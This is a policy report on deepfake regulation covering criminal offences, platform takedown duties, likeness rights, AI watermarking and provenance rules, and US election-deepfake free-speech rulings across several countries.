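The American federal offence begins later, at publication. US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) does not punish someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it, though a state law might. Almost every state has criminal rules on deepfakes, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. Under the federal Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the fake online without the person's consent and either intended or caused harm. Psychological harm is enough. They must also show that the fake is not a matter of public concern and that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting. If the person is under 18, they must instead prove that the defendant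 intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire.

This offence covers a fake only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic picture. A defendant could therefore argue that the offence does not cover a picture with a large "AI-generated" label.

South Korea's law goes furthest. In 2024, after journalists exposed Telegram groups that traded sexual deepfakes of classmates and teachers, the National Assembly made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view such deepfakes. It also stopped requiring proof that the maker intended to distribute them. Legislators removed the word "knowingly" from the clause on possession and viewing before the final vote, because they feared the word would give viewers an easy excuse. Korean criminal law still generally requires intent, so someone who opens a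 link without knowing what it contains should have a defence.

| Offence | State of mind | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: creating or requesting | Intentional, with no reasonable belief in consent | 6 months |
| England and Wales: sharing in aggravated cases | Aim of causing distress or getting sexual gratification | 2 years |
| United States: publishing | Knowing, with harm intended or caused (adults) or a listed intent (children) | 2 years, or 3 if the person shown is a child |
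| United States: threatening to publish | Aim of intimidating, coercing, extorting or causing distress | 18 months, or 30 if the person shown is a child |
| South Korea: making or distributing | General intent | 7 years |
| South Korea: possessing or viewing | General intent | 3 years |

A viewing offence lets police pursue viewers, whose requests and payments encourage people to make deepfakes. It also exposes far more people to prosecution, many of them very young.

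### Who has been prosecuted

South Korea has the most informative figures. In 2024 its police recorded 1,202 deepfake sex crimes and caught 682 suspects, of whom 548 were teenagers. In the best-known case, an adult man worked with others to make fakes of dozens of women, including graduates of Seoul National University. A court gave him ten years in prison, which an appeal court cut to nine. Police caught him with help that few victims can count on, from a campaigner who had spent about two years undercover on Telegram.

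In April 2026, an Ohio man became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and making obscene images of children. Because he faced several charges, the case does not show how prosecutors would fare in a case based only on a deepfake. Techdirt reported in July that police had also arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X had reported them. A service that logs requests can identify a user even when the victim has no way to do so.

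British prosecutors have been able to charge people for creating deepfakes only since February, so the older offence of sharing private sexual pictures is a better guide to what happens after a complaint. The charity Refuge obtained data from 24 police forces on 13,860 intimate-image offences recorded between January 2019 and July 2022. Only 4 per cent led to a charge. The rate may improve because the new offences do not require proof of intent to cause distress, as the older one did, but investigators will still have to find out who made the picture.

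### The 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also gives victims a way to get pictures removed without involving the police:

1. The person shown, or someone they authorise, uses the platform's removal process. The platform must explain it in plain language and make it easy to find.
2. They send a written notice with a signature, contact details and enough information to locate the picture. They must also state a good-faith belief that the picture is not consensual, with any information that helps the platform to judge this.
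3. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove any "known identical copies".
4. If the platform fails to act, the victim can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which can seek civil penalties.

Under the Act, victims can ask a platform to remove an image without first going to the police or a court. The Act doesn't let them sue a platform that ignores the request, so they depend on the FTC to enforce the removal duty. That duty is broader than the criminal offence in one respect, because it covers intimate pictures of the person in general and doesn't require a fake to be indistinguishable from a real photo. As worded, it should therefore cover labelled fakes too.

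The duty to find copies covers only identical ones on the platform's own service, so it excludes cropped or mirrored copies. The Act also does not explicitly require platforms to stop someone from uploading the picture again. The National Law Review reports that the FTC has advised companies to use hashing, in which software calculates a short code from a removed picture and compares it with the codes of new uploads. Some kinds of hash still match after small edits, so a platform that followed this advice would catch more copies than the Act requires.

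Platforms had a year to prepare before the FTC (2026) began enforcing the takedown duty on 19 May 2026. The agency also opened a website that day for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no removal process. It had already sent reminders to large companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then warned 12 nudification sites that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The FTC said in its letters to the sites that these were not formal findings that they had broken the law.

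These letters may do little against the sites' main business, because the takedown duty concerns pictures published on a platform. A site that makes a nude and sends it privately to the customer may have nothing to take down, even if its removal form meets every requirement.

### Faster deadlines in Britain and India

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 depends less on individual complaints. Platforms must assess the risk that people will use them for intimate-image abuse, reduce that risk, and remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act sets no fixed deadline for removal, but in February 2026 ministers announced plans for a 48-hour limit.

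India cut its deadlines the same month. Platforms there have two hours, down from 24, to act when someone complains about an intimate image of themselves, including a faked one. They have three hours, down from 36, to obey a court or government order to remove other illegal content.

A shorter deadline helps more when the victim finds the picture early. Suppose a picture gets half of its views in the first 24 hours, half of the rest in the next 24, and so on. If the victim complains as soon as it appears, removal after two hours prevents 94 per cent of the views, and removal after 48 hours prevents 25 per cent. If she finds it three days later, most of the views have already happened, and the two deadlines prevent only about 12 and 3 per cent. Real pictures spread less regularly, but the example suggests that finding pictures early can matter as much as removing them quickly. A two-hour limit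 leaves moderators almost no time to check a complaint.

### What audits and removal services have found

The clearest test of removal times predates the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, posted 50 AI-made nude pictures of invented people on X. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright violations. X removed all the pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

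The test covered one platform and few pictures, but the contrast is too large to be chance. If X had been removing even 11 per cent of pictures reported as non-consensual nudity, a sample of 25 would have had only about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no removals. The obvious explanation is that American law protected platforms from copyright claims only if they acted quickly on notices, but had no comparable rule for intimate pictures. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was meant to give platforms a similar legal reason to remove them, and repeating the experiment would cost little and show whether it has.

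Outsiders may struggle to tell how well platforms comply with removal requests, because the Act does not require platforms to publish how many they receive or how fast they respond. The FTC's complaint site will collect only the failures that victims report, so its data will not give the share of requests that lead to removal.

Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline gets about 90 per cent of the images it reports taken down, though its figures mostly cover real pictures rather than deepfakes. Members of Parliament who looked into the remainder in 2025 heard that about 30,000 images were still online, many of them on foreign sites that ignore requests. Requests evidently work well with companies that are willing to cooperate, but sites that refuse need a different remedy, such as blocking.

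### Suing the person who made it

A federal law of 2022 lets Americans sue over the disclosure of real intimate pictures. US Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would extend that right to sexual deepfakes. The person shown could sue anyone who knowingly:

- made or possessed the fake with intent to disclose it
- disclosed it
- solicited and received it
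- made it, even without planning to share it, if they knew or recklessly ignored that it harmed the person or was reasonably likely to

In each case the defendant must also have known, or recklessly ignored, that the person did not consent. The bill therefore covers some private creation, which the federal crime leaves out, as well as labelled fakes.

A winning plaintiff could choose either $150,000 or the sum of her actual losses and the defendant's profits. The fixed amount would rise to $250,000 if the fake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The court could also award punitive damages and legal costs, order the defendant to delete the fake, and let the victim sue under a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from the day she discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever is later. The exceptions in the 2022 law would carry over, including one for matters of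 public concern, which should protect most news reporting, but there is no separate exception for parody.

The bill has little open opposition but has not become law. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of politicians' positions, listed it on 2 December as awaiting a House vote. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist, returned in November to ask for a vote. Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House breaks in December without voting.

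Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that often opposes internet regulation, supports the bill and thinks it is specific enough not to censor lawful speech. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in 2024, saying that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. The current text makes that unlikely, because a platform that merely hosts a picture has rarely made, requested or knowingly disclosed it, and Section 230 would still protect the platform from most claims over its users' posts.

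### Rights over a face or a voice

The NO FAKES Act would give people a right over digital copies of their voice or face in any setting, including songs and advertisements, whereas the DEFIANCE Act covers only sexual images. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026 (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026). Platforms would have to take down unlicensed copies, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for copies as well as respond to complaints.

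The 2025 version of the bill had exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, but these did not cover sexually explicit copies. A comedian could use AI to imitate a senator's voice, but a documentary could use a copy of a dead singer only if viewers would not mistake it for a real recording. Like the DEFIANCE Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

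Denmark is trying to do something similar through copyright law. Nine parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, and the first draft was supposed to take effect on 31 March 2026 (Teilmann-Lock, 2025, *Copyright extension*). It did not, and the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October that she hopes can take effect at the new year (B.T., 2026, *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*).

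The bill would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent. A further right would protect artists against imitations of their performances, lasting in the draft until 50 years after the performer's death. Nobody would have to prove that the fake was sexual, fraudulent or harmful. Making a fake without sharing it would remain legal.

Satire, parody and political or social criticism would also remain legal, unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe admits that the line will be hard to draw and would leave that to the courts. Someone turned a photo from her own profile into a video in which she seemed to speak, and she told B.T. that a "satire" label at the end does not make such a video feel less intrusive.

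Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the Danish draft has no criminal penalty, so victims would have to sue for compensation or for a court order to remove the copies. Karttunen's *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (2026) describes a European debate about whether existing law makes such a right unnecessary. The Michigan experiment provides a practical argument for the Danish approach, because platforms already have staff and software for handling copyright complaints. But X probably responded to the threat of liability behind those complaints, and a Danish right would need a comparable threat to have the same effect.

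### False notices and wrongful removals

A system that removes pictures on the basis of a short statement can be abused. In 2016 Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined copyright notices sent to Google and found that about 4 per cent targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work. About another 28 per cent raised other doubts about their validity. Most of the notices came from automated systems, so the figures may not apply to a woman reporting a picture of herself.

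The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms an incentive to remove material. If a moderator thinks a notice has a one-in-ten chance of being valid, and the FTC penalised every mistake at the maximum, keeping the picture up would cost the platform an average of about $5,300. The platform is not liable for removing it in good faith, provided the circumstances make the abuse apparent. American copyright law lets an uploader contest a removal and get the material restored, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such procedure. Adult performers are most at risk of wrongful removal, since their lawful work looks like the material the Act covers.

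Even so, the case for fast removal is strong, because a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but a victim cannot make strangers forget what they have seen. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline, let uploaders appeal while the picture stays down, and penalize knowingly false notices. Victims would lose very little from the appeal or the penalty. The argument for fast removal is weaker for the NO FAKES Act and the Danish bill, which would cover far more speech and require platforms to decide quickly whether something is a joke.

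### Encrypted messages

The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts email and broadband providers but does not mention private messaging. Digital-rights groups fear that encrypted services, which cannot read what their users send, might have to weaken their encryption or scan messages on users' phones to comply.

The text gives such a service reasonable defences. It applies only to services that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, it requires a response to a notice rather than a general search, and the FTC can act only against a failure to "reasonably comply". A provider can still close the account of someone whom a recipient reports. But a company might have to argue these points in court, and a cautious one might prefer to change its product. An explicit exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages would remove the doubt, but the law would then not cover some sharing. That gap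 may be smaller than it seems, because Telegram's group chats, where much of the South Korean abuse took place, are not end-to-end encrypted, and Telegram could have removed the pictures.

### The work left to victims

Victims have to initiate both takedowns and lawsuits. If Hilton spent five minutes on a separate notice for each of 100,000 fakes, she would need more than four years of full-time work. The Act lets an authorised person send notices for her, which mainly helps victims who can pay someone or find a charity to do it. StopNCII, a free service run by the British organisation behind the Revenge Porn Helpline, reduces the work. It calculates a hash of the picture on the victim's own device and passes the hash to participating platforms, which can then block the picture without anyone sending it to them. British ministers also want one report per image to be enough. Neither measure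 works on sites that refuse to take part.

Suing is even harder. A victim can sue an unknown person and ask a court to make a platform reveal an account's details, but this costs money and fails if the offender hid his identity. A foreign offender may ignore the judgment. If thirty of the New Jersey girls had each won $150,000 under the DEFIANCE Act, boys who were still at school would have owed them $4.5 million and probably couldn't have paid. A court order to delete the images might have helped the girls more than damages.

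### Selling the right to one's own face

Someone else can also end up holding the right over a person's likeness. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who studies publicity rights, has warned that record labels and studios could use such laws to gain control over digital copies of performers. A young singer who needs a contract has little power to refuse a clause that grants this control.

The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act limited this risk. A living person could not sell the right outright, and an adult's licence had to be in writing, describe the intended uses and end within ten years. But ten years is most of many performers' careers, and a broad description could allow many uses. Requiring separate consent for each production would protect performers better, though it would make their digital copies less valuable to buyers. The problem hardly arises with the DEFIANCE Act, because it lets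 victims sue over abuse without creating a right they could sell.

### Would any of this reduce the number of deepfakes?

Takedowns, court orders and compensation help the person depicted, but they don't stop the offender from making another picture, which takes almost no money or effort. To reduce the number of deepfakes, the law has to make people less willing or less able to create them.

South Korea has gone furthest in trying to deter deepfake sex crimes, but recorded cases have not fallen. Police counted 1,553 in the 12 months from November 2024, just after the new offences took effect. That was 29 per cent more than in calendar year 2024. The increase does not prove that the law failed, because the two periods overlap, police were looking harder, and the scandal encouraged victims to come forward. Without an annual survey that uses the same questions each time, nobody can tell how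 much of the increase reflects more abuse and how much reflects more reporting.

The suspects' age is a reason to doubt that longer sentences would help much. When South Korea's education ministry surveyed 2,145 secondary pupils in late 2024, 89 per cent recognised sexual deepfakes as a crime, yet 55 per cent thought people made them as a prank. A teenager who sees making one as a joke among friends probably does not expect the police to find out. The Grok arrests suggest that a service that logs requests and reports abuse could change that expectation more than adding a year to the maximum sentence would.

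## Labels, watermarks and provenance records

Lawmakers hope that three techniques will help people recognise fake pictures, which someone must do before requesting a takedown or suing. A label is a notice that people can read or hear, such as "AI-generated" in the corner of a photo. A watermark is a signal inside the content that only software can find. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, stating where the file came from and how it was edited. None of the three shows whether the person in a picture consented to it.

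### What each technique can prove

Labels are easier to understand than watermarks or provenance records, but also easier to fake. Anyone can crop a label out of a deepfake or add one to a real photo to discredit it, so the presence or absence of a label doesn't prove whether an image is real.

A watermark is a statistical signal. Take an image of one million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A secret key sorts the pixels into two equal groups that look random to anyone without the key. The generator makes every pixel in the first group one level brighter and every pixel in the second one level darker, which nobody would notice. The detector uses the key to compare the groups' average brightness. If brightness varies across the image with a standard deviation of 50, then:

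- without the mark, the difference should be about 0, give or take 0.1
- with the mark, it should be about 2, or 20 times that margin

Such a difference would almost never occur by chance. In a crop of 10,000 pixels, though, the margin grows to 1, so a difference of 2 is only weak evidence. Modern watermarks use more complicated patterns. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) explains that some are built into the random noise from which an image generator starts. But the detector still needs a threshold for how strong a match must be to count.

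Provenance records rely on cryptography instead of statistics. The leading standard is C2PA, named after a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. In a study for the European Commission, Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, describes the process:

1. The AI service computes a hash of the image, of a kind that any edit would change.
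2. It writes a record containing the hash and details such as the model's name and the time.
3. It signs the record with a private key that only it holds.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature with the matching public key and recomputes the hash.

If both checks succeed, the record came from whoever holds the key, and nobody has altered the image since. This is stronger evidence than a watermark, but it does not prove that the record is true. C2PA does not require anyone to verify what the signer wrote, and Fritz found that it accepted signatures made with expired or even revoked certificates. Someone can also remove the whole record, so a file without one could be a fake whose record was removed or an ordinary photo.

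### How many flagged images are real

Researchers often test watermarks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Suppose a detector with that rate catches 90 per cent of AI-made images, and a platform runs it on 10,000 images, of which 2 per cent are AI-made:

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 200 | 180 |
| Real | 9,800 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 278 |

About 65 per cent of the flagged images are AI-made, so if a platform labelled all of them as fake, about 35 per cent of the labels would be wrong. Catching every AI-made image would raise the share of correct labels only to 67 per cent, while cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 real images would raise it to 95 per cent.

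Each company's detector finds only that company's watermark, so a fact-checker may have to use several, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. If 20 detectors each had an independent 1 per cent false-alarm rate, about 18 per cent of real images would set off at least one.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI-made. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must label deepfakes clearly by the time people first see them. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, deployers cannot use the provider's hidden mark in place of a label.

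Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that smaller companies face whichever is lower, as they do under the nudification ban.

The Act exempts personal use from the labelling duty. This leaves a large gap, because the exemption covers a deepfake posted on social media even if millions of people see it. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that does not spoil them, such as one in the end credits.

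The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the details. It is voluntary, but companies that do not sign have to show national authorities that their own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The published list does not include xAI, whose Grok chatbot caused the January scandal, or the image company Midjourney.

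Signatories must normally put both a signed record and a watermark in images, audio and video, because no single technique yet meets the Act's requirements. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *MTG leads European Commission report on technical solutions* describes a separate study of audio that reached the same conclusion. Using both helps because re-saving a file can delete the record but leave the watermark, while the record, if it survives, gives details that a watermark may not.

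Signatories must also offer a detector, free in nearly all cases. Their marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, and signatories must test the marks against deliberate attacks. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate. Until the field agrees on benchmarks, each company can use its own tests, subject to review by the authorities, so one company's "low" error rate may be ten times another's.

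By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, explains that a shared system could send each query to the right detector, or a public signpost in the file could show users which detector to try (IPTC, 2026). Either approach would save fact-checkers time and avoid most of the extra false alarms from running 20 detectors.

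### Disputes over the EU rules

Text watermarks have caused the most argument. Plain text cannot carry a provenance record, so the Code relies on a watermark that slightly changes which words a model chooses. After Anthropic announced one for Claude in August, critics said it must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The Code therefore exempts texts of up to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

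Watermarks are also hard to detect in short texts. Suppose a watermarked model takes 65 per cent of its tokens from a secret half of the vocabulary, compared with 50 per cent in unmarked text. An unmarked 20-token message would still have 13 or more tokens from that half about 13 per cent of the time, but an unmarked 200-token message would have 130 or more less than once in 50,000 times.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects more generally that a stronger watermark usually requires larger changes to the content. This is true of any given method, though a better method can improve the trade-off without removing it. In the pixel example, changing each pixel by ten levels instead of one would make the mark easier to detect in a small crop, but viewers might notice it.

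WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with video, complained that the rules on signed records in the second draft of the Code did not address privacy. A record that named the creator could endanger an activist who had used AI to blur faces in protest footage. The final text encourages companies to leave out privacy-sensitive information, and the Act does not require anyone to record who made an image.

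Marking rules are harder to apply to open-weight models. Article 50 applies to finished AI systems, including open-source ones, but the law firm William Fry points out that the makers of the underlying models are only "encouraged" to build in marking. A company that builds an app on such a model must mark the app's output, but a person who runs the model at home for private use has no such duty.

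### China, India and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and put far more responsibility on platforms. AI services must add a visible label to content that could mislead people and put a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers that the content is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made, depending on the evidence. Users must declare AI content when they post it. A service may leave off the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the service keeps records for at least six months.

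India's rules, in force since February 2026, require services that make synthetic content to label it prominently and, where technically feasible, to embed a lasting identifier. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic uploads. An earlier draft would have required labels to cover at least 10 per cent of an image, but the government dropped this after companies objected. Services must also try to prevent illegal content, including sexual fakes, from being made at all, whether or not it is labelled.

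California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2026 to providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detector. Violations cost $5,000 each per day. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it out. From 2028, camera makers will have to offer signed records, which would help people show that a photo is authentic.

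| | Who must mark | Who must keep the mark | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of generative AI systems | Signatories of the Code, for files that their AI systems process | Professional users who publish deepfakes |
| China | AI services | Everyone, through a ban on malicious removal | AI services, platforms and users who post |
| India | Services that make synthetic content | Those services and platforms | Those services and large platforms |
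| California | Providers with over a million monthly users | Large platforms, from 2027 | Large platforms, from 2027 |

Of the four, the EU has the weakest provisions for platforms. The Code only encourages signatories that run a social network or search engine to preserve the marks, although that is where most people would need them.

### Can a watermark survive an attack?

In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Harvard, proved a general limit in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They called a watermark "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power could erase it without seriously damaging the content. Their proof assumes that an attacker can:

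- judge whether an output is still good
- make small random changes that often keep it good, and that could eventually lead to almost any other good output

Under these assumptions, strong watermarking is impossible, even if the attacker knows neither the secret key nor how the watermark works. A watermark with few false alarms can be present in only a small share of all possible good outputs, so an attacker who can reach a nearly random good output will probably reach an unmarked one.

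Miotti and Wasil cite this research as showing that "robust watermarking is impossible" and that people can remove watermarks trivially. The theorem is narrower than both claims. It concerns determined attackers, so it does not rule out marks that survive ordinary editing, and it does not show that every attack is easy. Their argument that regulators should not treat watermarks as a substitute for other rules is better supported.

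Later tests have given mixed results. In a competition linked to the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the winning team removed about 96 per cent of the watermarks with little loss of image quality. *SERUM* (2026) presents a newer image watermark that held up much better. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, its detector found over 99 per cent of marks after four kinds of removal attempt, and about 91 and 88 per cent after the two most aggressive kinds. Detection rates for rival watermarks collapsed under the strongest attacks.

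These results are compatible because SERUM's developers chose the attacks for their own test, whereas the competitors were trying to win a prize. A watermark usually looks strongest when it is new, so a fair comparison would give skilled outsiders several months to attack SERUM. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) explains that developers cannot prepare fully because AI tools can redraw the same scene in different pixels, which is much harder to withstand than compression or cropping, and these tools keep changing.

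### What companies and platforms do with the marks

Watermarks help only if companies use them. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU duties began, and found that 38 per cent marked their output adequately and 8 per cent adequately labelled deepfakes. Many customers want images with no sign of AI, which discourages providers from marking them, but developers also want to recognise AI images to keep them out of training data. The legal duty should have raised both figures, and repeating the study now would show by how much.

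Marked files often lose their provenance records before they reach the viewer. Fritz reports that C2PA data often exceed 10 kilobytes, sometimes more than the image itself, and that many sites strip such data to save space or protect privacy. Marks also get lost between businesses, as when an image passes from an AI tool to an advertising agency, an editing program and a publisher. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) warns that each company may assume another is responsible for the mark.

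Two tests from 2025 suggest that platforms were bad at disclosing the origin of AI-made content. Indicator posted more than 500 AI-made images and videos on major social networks, which correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of them. The *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried a C2PA record, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and they had to open the description to see it. Several of these companies had publicly backed C2PA, so the failure probably had more to do with priorities than technology. California's 2027 rule will show whether a legal duty changes that.

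### Do labels change what people believe?

Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed misleading AI-made images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Every label they tested reduced belief in the claims that went with the images, but labels that only identified the image as AI-made had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people in the United States and Britain rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling headlines "false". A charity that labels an AI illustration of a real famine may therefore lose some credibility.

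Labels can also make unlabelled pictures more persuasive. In a 2025 survey of over 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that false claims illustrated with real, unlabelled photos seemed more credible when other images carried AI labels. Viewers apparently took the missing label as a sign that the claim was true. Someone passing off a real photo of an old flood as today's would benefit from this mistake. In an earlier experiment with 595 people, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues found that provenance records with missing or invalid parts sometimes led people to disbelieve honest images.

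A warning that a video is fake may not undo the video's effect, even on people who believe the warning. In three experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many who had read a warning and believed the video was fake still let it influence their judgement of the person's guilt.

These were mostly short online experiments, so they may not predict how people respond after years of seeing labels. But they give lawmakers a reason to prefer labels that say what is misleading about a picture over ones that say only how it was made. To apply such labels, a platform would have to check the content, which costs far more than reading a hidden mark.

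### Sexual fakes and people who will not label

A sexual deepfake humiliates the person shown even when it is labelled. According to DLA Piper, France's general rule allows people to share a deepfake of someone without their consent if its artificial origin is obvious or disclosed, but sexual deepfakes fall under a separate offence.

Another objection to labels is that offenders will not use them. This is a good argument against relying on visible labels, but a weaker one against automatic watermarks, which mainstream services add whether or not the user wants them. A teenager who got a nude image past such a service's filter would probably not know how to remove the watermark. But an operator of an offshore nudification site who ignores the EU's ban is unlikely to obey a marking rule, and software that detects unmarked AI images is not yet reliable enough to make up for this. The Code says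 such software was not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

Marking AI-made images helps platforms sort them, even if people who want to deceive viewers avoid the marks. Suppose that 20 per cent of the images on a platform are AI-made and that software can find a mark in 80 per cent of those. If it raises no false alarms, only about 5 per cent of the unmarked images would be AI-made, and moderators looking for unmarked fakes would have fewer images to search. But viewers might trust unmarked images more, even though these would include most of the fakes meant to deceive them.

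Under the Code, anyone who checks a file can download a signed result with the time and a hash of the file. A victim suing a developer could use this result in court to show which company's system made the picture, and regulators could use it as evidence that the company's safeguards failed. The result would not identify the user, so police would still need the company's logs, if it kept any.

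## Election deepfakes and freedom of speech

More than half of American states restrict AI-made fakes of political candidates, many by requiring a label. Federal judges have ruled against several of these laws since 2024. These rulings are relevant to ControlAI's proposal because a ban on all deepfakes would also cover political satire and attack adverts. American courts protect both more strongly than most speech.

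### Bans and label duties

Some laws ban deceptive fakes of candidates for a set period before an election, others allow them if they carry a notice, and many combine the two approaches. California's AB 2839 applied within 120 days of an election and exempted adverts labelled as "manipulated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

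Legislators mainly worry about fakes released just before an election, because a candidate can sue but no court will rule before the polls close. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Slovakia bars campaigning shortly before an election, which made it harder for him to reply. His party came second, though nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

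### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice told people in nearly 10,000 phone calls to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the calls. Kramer said he wanted to show how dangerous AI was.

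The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed someone else's number. A phone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. The defence had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved its date, and that Biden was not a candidate because he was not on the ballot.

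Older law therefore punished the misuse of the telephone network but not the fake itself. If Kramer had posted the same recording on a social network, the rules on caller identification would not have applied. Biden won by more than 50,000 write-in votes, so the calls would not have changed the result even if everyone who got one had stayed at home.

### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Judges usually test an election deepfake law in three steps:

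1. They ask whether the law depends on what the speech is about. A limit on loudspeakers at night applies to any message, but a rule about fakes of candidates applies because of the subject, which makes it "content-based".
2. They ask whether the speech falls within a traditional exception, such as fraud or defamation.
3. If it does not, the law must pass "strict scrutiny". The state has to show a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive measure would work.

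The First Amendment can protect a statement even if it is a lie. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it. Defamation requires damage to a reputation, and a politician must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Intimate images are not a traditional exception to free speech protection, but several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing them without consent.

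### How the state laws have fared

| Law | What it does | Position in the latest rulings |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Lets people sue over deceptive election fakes | Struck down, August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove or label them | Struck down, August 2025, then appealed |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Bans unlabelled fakes from February to the general election in even-numbered years | Struck down, January 2026 |
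| Montana's 2025 law | Requires labels on negative AI adverts within 60 days of an election | Blocked for one political committee, September 2026 |
| Minnesota's election law | Makes sharing election deepfakes a crime | In force |

The California cases began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advert in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom said that such a video should be illegal and signed both bills that September. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X and the satirical site the Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges.

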